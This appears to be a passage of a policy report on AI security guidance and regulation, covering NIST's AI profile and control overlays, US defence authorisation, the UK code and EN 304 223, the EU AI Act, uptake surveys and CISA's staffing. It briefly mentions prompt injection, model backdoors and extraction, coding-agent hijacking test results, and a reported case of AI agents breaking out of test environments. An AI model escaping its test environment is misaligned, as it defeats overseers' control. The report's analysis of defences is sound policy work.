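NIST is writing two sets of documents that would bring AI into its existing security frameworks. The broader one is a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that any organisation might aim for, such as protecting stored data. A profile picks out the outcomes that matter most in a particular setting. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, sort the work into three areas:

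- **Secure:** protecting the organisation's own AI systems, such as a bank's fraud model.
- **Defend:** using AI for defence, for example to search the bank's network logs for intruders.
- **Thwart:** withstanding attacks carried out with AI, such as phishing emails that a model wrote.

The core of the draft, numbered IR 8596, is six tables, one for each of the framework's functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each table shows the three areas side by side, which should help a bank's managers set priorities. But an outcome such as "Stored data is protected" is still too general to audit without a more specific control like the unemployment office's.

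NIST published the draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May. In late 2026 the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The more detailed documents are overlays on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies already have to use. NIST selects controls from the catalogue to make baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. An overlay can adapt a baseline to a particular technology by adding controls, filling in blanks that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, or explaining how a control applies.

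For a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) outlined the first overlay, which covers predictive AI. It has two example settings: a model that predicts when equipment will fail, and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The entry for control SC-07(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", shows how the overlay works:

1. The moderate baseline doesn't include this control, so the overlay would add it.
2. It applies when an organisation deploys and maintains a model. NIST assumes that ordinary IT measures may be enough during training.
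3. The discussion explains what is different about AI. Outsiders may extract information about the model or its training data just by using the application.
4. It suggests testing for this, with a frequency that may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.
5. Codes link the control to attacks in NIST's catalogue, in this case the ones on privacy.

The outline gives 11 controls in this form. Six are outside the moderate baseline, so an agency that already meets that baseline would have to do more under the overlay. But NIST doesn't change the wording of any of the 11 requirements, and it fills in a blank for only one, vulnerability scanning. Agencies would have to scan when they deploy a system and after significant changes to the model, but they would still choose the regular interval themselves. For the other ten, NIST adds only discussion, often with verbs such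 as "consider". The discussion helps people apply a control, but auditors test the requirement, so two agencies could protect their models very differently and both pass.

That may change, since the outline was an early sample and lists 48 more candidates, from differential privacy to voltage controls. NIST plans five reports.

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
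| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, singly or in groups |

The work is running late. NIST first aimed to issue a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it planned to publish drafts of the first two reports by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists no draft after the January outline, and its latest update, on 20 October 2026, announces the project's new name. The unemployment office's summariser is generative AI, so the office would need IR 8605B and probably has a long wait. Once published, the overlay would still be optional, since NIST invites organisations to use whichever of its suggestions apply to them.

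### How a military AI system gets permission to operate

The US defence department already requires somebody to assess and authorise every system it uses, with or without AI. DoD (2025) explains how this works for AI in version 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. Suppose an Army base wants to use its own server to run a model that predicts pump failures.

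1. **Categorise.** The system's owner works out how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do.
2. **Choose controls.** The owner starts from the controls for national security systems and adapts them, recording each deviation in a security plan.
3. **Assess the model.** A model isn't a complete system, so it doesn't get an authorisation of its own. The team reviews its code, checks the integrity of its files, looks into its suppliers and tests its performance. It also collects a software bill of materials.
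4. **Assess the server.** The server goes through the full process, including scans for known flaws. If a scan finds any of high or critical severity, administrators fix them and the team retests the model, because a change to the server might affect it.
5. **Decide.** The model's evidence joins the server's in one package, which goes to an authorising official. If serious flaws remain, the official can refuse permission or justify in writing why the system should run anyway.
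6. **Keep checking.** A "plan of action and milestones" tracks the unresolved flaws until somebody closes them. The team goes on monitoring, and should reconsider the system's category at least whenever it comes up for a new authorisation.

The fifth step is the most valuable, because a particular person has to accept the risk. If the model later fails because of a known flaw, investigators can find out who let it run and why. The 2023 and 2024 joint guidelines have no equivalent step.

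The guide is less strict than the process it describes. DoD lets stakeholders decide which of the guide's AI-related controls are appropriate and feasible. It doesn't apply the guide to systems already in operation, though it encourages their owners to use it for upgrades and annual reviews. But owners can't use this freedom to skip steps or accept unmanageable risks.

The evidence is also likely to be stronger for the server than for the model. Weaknesses in trained models seldom have the CVE numbers that scanners look for, so a package could contain a clean scan but no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor. DoD partly makes up for this by calling for tests in realistic, contested conditions. It relies heavily on MITRE's ATLAS for threats to AI. ATLAS is updated monthly, so an official who uses only the guide's July 2025 tables will miss more threats with each update.

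### "Shall" and "should" in the British code and the European standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. It builds on the 2023 guidelines and adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life. Its 13 principles are, in brief:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Make staff aware of threats to AI. 2. Design for security as well as performance. 3. Assess threats and manage risks. 4. Enable people to take responsibility for the system. |
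| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and other people the system affects. |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. |

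The government meant the code to become an international standard and took it to ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI issued a technical specification based on the code in April 2025, and then a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which keeps the 13 principles.

Each principle has more detailed provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. To claim that it meets the standard, a company must satisfy every requirement that applies to it, but it can skip the recommendations. For example, the British code says developers *shall* test a model for security before releasing it and *should* use independent testers. The unemployment office's supplier could have its own staff do the testing and still comply.

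The word "shall" sets out what a company must do if it claims to conform to the standard or if a customer writes the standard into a contract, but it doesn't make the standard law. A requirement that says "shall" can also be vague. An auditor can easily confirm that the supplier tested the summariser, but trying ten well-known attacks in an afternoon could meet the requirement as readily as hiring experts for a month. The office should therefore ask for the test report as well as the claim of conformity.

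### Binding law in the European Union and the United States

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist outsiders' attempts to exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data or pre-trained components, inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

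The act defines high risk by what a system is for. AI that assesses people's eligibility for public benefits is high-risk, and so is AI used as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity. A bank's credit-scoring model is also high-risk, but the act makes an exception for AI used to detect financial fraud.

The duty was meant to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and a year later to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 55 contains a separate duty to protect the most capable general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025.

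A provider that breaches Article 15 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the providers of most listed uses assess their own systems before selling them, and an authority may examine them only after something has gone wrong. Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to give "appropriate" a technical meaning. Once the European Commission has officially cited one of these standards, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply. EN 304 223 isn't one of them, so a company that meets every "shall" in it would have useful evidence but would still have to show separately that it satisfies Article 15.

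The United States has no comparable law for AI in general, but Congress can bind the defence department and, through it, its suppliers. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, has two main provisions on AI security. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI, covering threats such as tampering with models, prompt injection and model extraction. Section 1513 requires the department to develop a security framework for AI that it can impose on contractors through its procurement rules.

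The second provision could affect more companies. A contractor can ignore a joint guide, but not a clause in its contract. It will usually have to pass that clause on to its own suppliers. Ordinary customers might also benefit if a laboratory finds it simpler to protect all copies of a model in the same way.

### The products of NSPM-11

NSPM-11 called for baseline AI security practices and standard testing methods by 3 October 2026. Neither was public by early December. They may well exist but still be under White House review or, for the testing methods, classified. Until they are public, outsiders can't know what they require beyond the few words in the order.

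NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the joint guidance on control incidents released in mid-October, is voluntary, so it does not provide the missing baseline. It refers throughout to specific parts of the Cybersecurity Framework, which is a step towards checkable requirements. A laboratory that already reports against the framework could add the practices to its existing reviews.

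Other orders set up rules that could include the missing baseline. In NSPM-11, the White House also called for a policy within 90 days on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. A week later, it issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which covers the cybersecurity of national security systems in general. Agencies that own such systems must follow directives from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. Relevant NIST standards also apply as a minimum unless the committee decides otherwise.

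This may not make NIST's overlays compulsory for these systems. NIST calls them guidelines and plans to issue them as reports, so an agency could argue that they aren't "standards". The committee could settle the matter with one directive. It could also make the NSPM-11 baseline binding the same way, even if the public never sees it.

NSPM-11 will probably bind companies through contracts. In its briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's four pillars, including assurance, to become contract requirements. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

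One part of that policy is already specific enough to test. The government wants to be sure that no company can materially modify an AI system that a mission depends on without federal knowledge and approval. If the model runs on a government server, an auditor can record a hash of its weights and check each month that it hasn't changed. If it runs in the vendor's cloud, the auditor needs the vendor's cooperation, or hardware that can prove which model is running. The rule may also delay urgent security fixes while they wait for approval.

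### Accountability, paperwork and age

The routes differ most in who has to answer for a failure.

| Route | Who has to comply | Who checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's profile and overlays | Nobody, while they are drafts | Nobody | Nothing |
| Defence department authorisation | Owners of the department's systems, including those that contractors run | The authorising official | The system stays off, or the official accepts the risk in writing |
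| British code and EN 304 223 | Companies that choose to, or whose customers insist | The company, a customer or a hired auditor | The company loses its claim to conform, and perhaps a contract |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI in the EU, once the duty applies | Usually the provider, then a national authority | A fine, or an order to withdraw the system |
| US defence authorisation act | The department, then contractors through their contracts | The department | A contractor may lose work |

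Requirements most help the weaker party to a sale. The unemployment office can't judge whether its supplier has done enough to protect the summariser, but it can ask for a claim of conformity and sue if the claim is false. Careful suppliers also gain, because competitors can no longer undercut them by skipping the work. Nguyen and Horowitz argue that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and neither buyers nor careful suppliers benefit if nobody can check the claim.

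Organisations tend to produce a lot of paperwork because it is the easiest evidence to verify. For example, most of the federal assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure fully documented their method, but none fully evaluated the level of risk. An agency with two security specialists may spend weeks collecting evidence for controls it already meets, and have no time left to attack its own system. Auditors can reduce this by testing a few controls themselves, without notice, and asking for fewer documents about the rest.

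Requirements about AI also go out of date unusually fast. The outline of NIST's overlays uses attack codes from the 2025 edition of NIST's attack catalogue. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, before any full draft of an overlay had appeared. The draft edition has a new focus on agents and a separate index of attacks on them. NIST will have to recheck every link between a control and an attack.

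A numerical limit can fail even sooner. Suppose a buyer in 2026 had required that attackers succeed against a coding agent less than 5% of the time. In Anthropic's coding tests, Claude Opus 5 without extra filters would have met that limit against the earlier automated attacker but failed badly against the stronger one. The buyer would need to specify how skilled the attacker and how recent the attacks must be, and keep revising both.

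Broad wording stays applicable longer than specific wording. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but its phrase about inputs that make a model err arguably covers it, especially as the German and French agencies class indirect prompt injection as a form of evasion. Broad wording also creates uncertainty, because a provider may not learn what "appropriate" means until an authority or a court disagrees with the provider's interpretation.

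The best compromise is probably to put a broad duty in law and the details in standards that experts can revise quickly. SP 800-53 already allows this on a small scale, since an organisation can change the number in a blank without rewriting the control. It would also help if auditors focused on what a system can do. A test of how well a model resists hostile emails may be out of date in months, but a requirement such as "the assistant has no tool that can send email outside the bank" will mean the same thing in five years, and an auditor can check it in an afternoon.

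## Whether the guidance is followed and whether it works

The guidance works only if organisations know about it, apply it and suffer fewer successful attacks as a result. An auditor can check whether one office has removed its assistant's email tool, but not whether the guidance as a whole works. There is reasonable evidence about awareness, much less about use, and almost none about effect. Most of this evidence comes from Britain, where the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which developed the AI code of practice, also commissions surveys on cyber security.

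### Who has heard of it

Most companies that sell AI security services have heard of the British code. For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 50 of them between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 92% had heard of the code and 86% had heard of EN 304 223, the European standard based on it. Half named the code when asked which guidelines they use to create or sell services, before it had come up in the survey.

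The sample includes almost half of the about 111 firms in the market, but each firm accounts for two percentage points in the results, and firms that follow government policy were probably more likely to answer a government survey. The surveyed firms also have a commercial reason to know the code. Only 16% said they refer to it when dealing with clients.

Ordinary businesses know much less about government advice. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos questioned random samples of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* says the survey is meant to represent businesses of all sizes, including the small ones that other surveys often miss. When asked where they get advice, only 1% of businesses named the NCSC.

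Ipsos also read out the names of several government initiatives. The list left out the AI code but included a sister code on software security, which 22% of businesses said they recognised. That figure is probably too high, because some people say yes to any plausible name. The software code was only a few months old, yet fewer businesses (17%) said they knew Cyber Essentials, a long-established government certificate for basic security.

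Low awareness may matter less than it seems, because 48% of businesses have an outside cyber security provider. A small bakery doesn't need to read the guidance if its provider does, though it then depends on the provider to pass on the relevant parts.

### How many organisations apply it

DSIT's survey asked about AI for the first time in this edition.

| | Businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|
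| Use some AI tools | 21% | 18% |
| Are adopting AI or actively considering it | 10% | 7% |
| *Of those two groups together:* | | |
| Have security practices for AI | 24% | 27% |
| Plan to have them within 12 months | 38% | 37% |
| Have no plans for them | 31% | 28% |

The 24% is a share of a group that includes businesses only considering AI. The share among actual users could be higher, but no more than about 35% (24% of 31, divided by 21), which assumes that every business with such practices already uses AI. The answers are also self-reported, and "practices" could mean anything from a rule against pasting customers' details into a chatbot to a full testing programme. The share that follows anything like the agencies' guidance must therefore be smaller. If the businesses with plans carry them out, the 24% should rise to about 60% in the next survey. Comparing that forecast with the actual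 result would help show how seriously to take such answers.

Many businesses remember official advice but do not act on it. In DSIT's survey, 58% remembered at least one government initiative or guide on cyber security. Of those, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing, up from 39% a year earlier. So about 22% of all businesses remembered some guidance and acted on it.

Interviews with some respondents suggest why. Some smaller businesses thought the guidance was meant for larger organisations and couldn't apply it to their own. One owner wanted a "really simple" guide to what a small business needs to think about. The joint guides on AI, which refer to hardware security modules and mutual TLS, are much more technical than that. Businesses also don't always act on security problems they know about. One medium-sized wholesale or retail business adopted a new customer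 database even though an employee had pointed out that it didn't support multi-factor login.

The only public bodies these figures cover are schools, colleges and universities, so they leave out unemployment offices and government departments. No report from 2025 or 2026 by a US inspector general, the GAO or Britain's National Audit Office seems to measure how many government bodies follow the AI guidance. The GAO's review of risk assessments for critical infrastructure examined what federal agencies had written but didn't check what operators did afterwards. DSIT uses an online survey to track uptake of a different code, its *Cyber Governance Code of Practice*. A similar survey for the AI code would be cheap, but the organisations that chose to answer would probably be those most interested in following it.

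### Counting gaps in the documents

Some researchers have assessed the documents instead of the organisations that use them. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) examines three frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. It identifies 136 security concerns and scores the frameworks on risk severity, potential for attack, the share of concerns left unresolved, and root causes. By the paper's count, NIST's framework fails to address 69.23% of the risks identified in it, and the British toolkit leaves 80% of high-risk concerns unresolved. ALTAI scored worst on potential for attack, at 0.51.

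The scores depend on judgements about what counts as a concern, how serious it is, and how much a document must include to address it. Another team could reasonably judge these differently. The decimal places are not meaningful, because each percentage is based on at most 136 concerns and reclassifying one would change it by at least 0.7 points.

The comparison is also a little unfair to NIST. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that NIST's framework covers seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and "secure and resilient" is only one. NIST describes attacks in a separate catalogue, and a company that used both documents would have fewer gaps. None of the three frameworks is one of the cybersecurity agencies' joint guides, so the comparison doesn't show how complete those guides are. Its list of concerns could help in deciding what to add to the frameworks, but I wouldn't use the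 scores to rank them. Even a document that covered every attack might not be read.

### Whether it prevents attacks

Nobody seems to have compared how often attacks succeed against organisations that follow the AI guidance and similar ones that don't. The existing evidence is about single measures, such as the filters that made Anthropic's coding agents harder to hijack in tests. Those tests are good evidence for using filters, but they are little help in predicting what happens to a company that adopts a whole guide.

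A fair test of whether Cyber Essentials works would have to compare businesses of similar size in similar industries, preferably before and after they adopted the guidance. The scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, access control, protection against malware, and patching. In DSIT's survey, 70% of large businesses had controls in all five areas, compared with 24% of businesses overall. Yet 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 43% overall. Large businesses report more attacks because they are more attractive targets, have more employees for criminals to send phishing emails to, and probably notice more of them.

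Such a study would also have to be large. Suppose that each year 2% of organisations using AI suffer a successful attack on it, and that following the guidance halves the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations that follow the guidance and as many that don't. DSIT's survey probably reached only around 500 businesses that use AI.

Researchers would also need to know about the attacks. Only 40% of businesses that had a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one outside the organisation. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI and other AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose that agents had broken out of their test environments, sometimes doing so only after independent researchers had found the cases.

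It would be easier to find out whether the British code has changed what businesses do. IFF Research's *AI cyber security project showcase* (2025) describes interviews about AI and security practices conducted in January and February 2024, about a year before the code came out. Asking a similar sample the same questions would at least allow a comparison of practices before and after the code.

### CISA's staff and budget

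Getting a waterworks to use a guide takes more people than publishing it, because somebody has to visit, test the systems and answer the phone. CISA published its guidance on AI in industrial control systems and on agents after losing much of its staff, so its list of publications is a poor measure of what it can still do.

Nearly 1,000 people, about a third of the workforce, had left CISA or active service there by mid-2025, according to an August letter from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). They included many key experts in areas such as AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have reduced CISA's funded posts from 3,732 to 2,649, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). The administration also sought a $495 million cut, which Congress reduced to around $300 million,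 as McKay reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026).

The budget request for fiscal 2027 would leave CISA with 2,865 posts and about $2.49 billion. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that calls CISA "in tatters", puts the cut at $700 million, while AFCEA, a defence technology association, puts the net reduction at just over $385 million after internal transfers. The smaller figure is the better guide to what CISA would lose. Congress had not decided on the request by early December, and a temporary measure funds the government until 11 December.

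The total matters less for the guidance than where the cuts would fall. Cybersecurity Dive lists the main changes:

| Would shrink or go | Would grow |
|---|---|
| About 240 penetration tests for infrastructure operators and others, or 60% of the total | 53 posts for coordinators who work with the states |
| 71 field advisers who help local governments and utilities | 137 posts that CISA considers critical |
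| The division for outreach, including international affairs | 8 posts to help other agencies advise their sectors |
| $45 million for training partners | $66 million more for a programme that protects federal networks |

If 240 tests are 60% of the total, about 160 would remain for the whole country. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that the outreach programme would lose 120 of its 145 posts. Outreach staff explain guidance to those who have to follow it, and the international staff presumably help arrange joint guidance with other countries.

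In late August, CISA ended six kinds of free security assessment for infrastructure operators, saying it was eliminating redundant services. James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay about local water utilities with 12 employees, where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time". A utility that small is unlikely to work through the principles for AI in control systems without help.

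CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, insists that the agency is ready. Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that about 400 candidates are going through recruitment or security clearance and that Andersen plans at least 600 more hires. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council calls it "deeply confused" to boast of new staff while asking for a smaller budget. But the hiring plan is close to what the budget would fund. If the nearly 1,000 people who left were a third of the workforce, about 2,000 stayed, and another 1,000 would bring CISA to around 3,000, slightly more than the budget would pay for. Brooking's criticism applies better to the work that the budget would end.

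The new staff may also be less useful for this purpose than those who left. Andersen wants people who can "pivot from day to day" instead of specialists in one sector (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). That makes sense for a small agency facing many kinds of emergency, but advising a water company on an AI model for its pumps takes someone who understands both pumps and AI. The Secretary of Homeland Security has said that rebuilding will take about 12 months, possibly longer, after a new director is confirmed. The nominee, Michael LoSapio of Palantir, faces opposition from both parties, so CISA probably won't recover before the end of 2027.

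Walkinshaw and four other House Democrats asked the GAO to study the effects of the cuts and acknowledged that "little is known" about them so far. Having fewer advisers and tests probably leaves some operators less secure, but nobody has measured this.

### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force had adopted its charter by mid-October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon is his deputy. CISA has had no visible part in it.

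Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, which already handles those relationships. Coordination with companies was a problem before the task force existed. In May, an industry source said that companies had found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Frequent leadership changes probably make coordination harder. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, left in November, and Clayton is also doing that job until the Senate confirms a successor.

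The White House responds that creating the task force shows that Trump treats cyber security as a top priority, and a senior official told Sabin that Clayton's jobs overlap. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a coordinated programme to modernise federal systems. One person with three related posts may well settle disputes between agencies faster, but this doesn't address the experts' worry about whom a hospital or a waterworks can call. CISA may still have a role behind the scenes despite its absence from public discussions, and it kept publishing guidance and alerts through the autumn.

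The task force could help the guidance most by improving the evidence. At its meeting on 12 November, members discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, and Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Regular reports of both kinds would give researchers much of the data they lack. But existing legal protection is uncertain. Reuters reported that the 2015 law on sharing threat information, which had been due to lapse in September, would now expire in December.

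### Does voluntary guidance change anything?

Sceptics can point to the 46% of businesses that saw government advice and did nothing. Some AI security firms in DSIT's market survey were also doubtful, and the average rating for the code's likely influence on their services was 6.1 out of 10. Even some that scored it highly said it mainly confirmed what they already did, in which case it changed little. About half of the firms said legislation would encourage them to offer more services, and 70% said client demand would, but these firms would profit from both.

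Defenders of voluntary guidance reply that it gains force when customers, insurers and auditors start asking for it. Cyber Essentials is the best test of this claim. Between the last two surveys, the share of large businesses that hold the certificate rose from 21% to 35%, and the share that require their suppliers to hold it rose from 10% to 26%. The latest survey included only 155 large businesses, so the exact figures are uncertain, but DSIT found both increases statistically significant.

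In interviews, organisations described pressure from clients and insurers to get the Cyber Essentials certificate. A small technology business was looking into it "purely because clients are asking for it". A charity said that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without it. Another charity had never found the standard very useful, but was considering the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, because insurers increasingly ask for it. Such pressure can lead organisations to consider voluntary guidance even if they doubt its value. Still, only 5% of all businesses hold the certificate, and 3% require it of suppliers.

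The AI guides will be harder to spread this way. Cyber Essentials has five areas and a certificate, so an insurer can ask whether a company is certified. The large property company that requires Cyber Essentials Plus from new suppliers chose it because trained auditors visit and test the systems. An insurer can't ask the same question about the joint guidance on agents, which has no pass mark, but it could ask about EN 304 223.

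No public contract clause or procurement rule seems to name one of the joint guides. The closest case is Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, which gave companies a reason to follow other voluntary guidance. A company could defend itself in court partly by showing that it had followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, so companies that had adopted the framework to gain this defence could no longer count on having it.

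Procurement may yet do more. The US defence department plans a framework for contractors, and the Chambers legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* describes the British government as moving towards standards, procurement and product regulation to improve security. But contract clauses would have to name specific measures. Otherwise, lawyers would have to settle what the guidance requires, as security teams do now.
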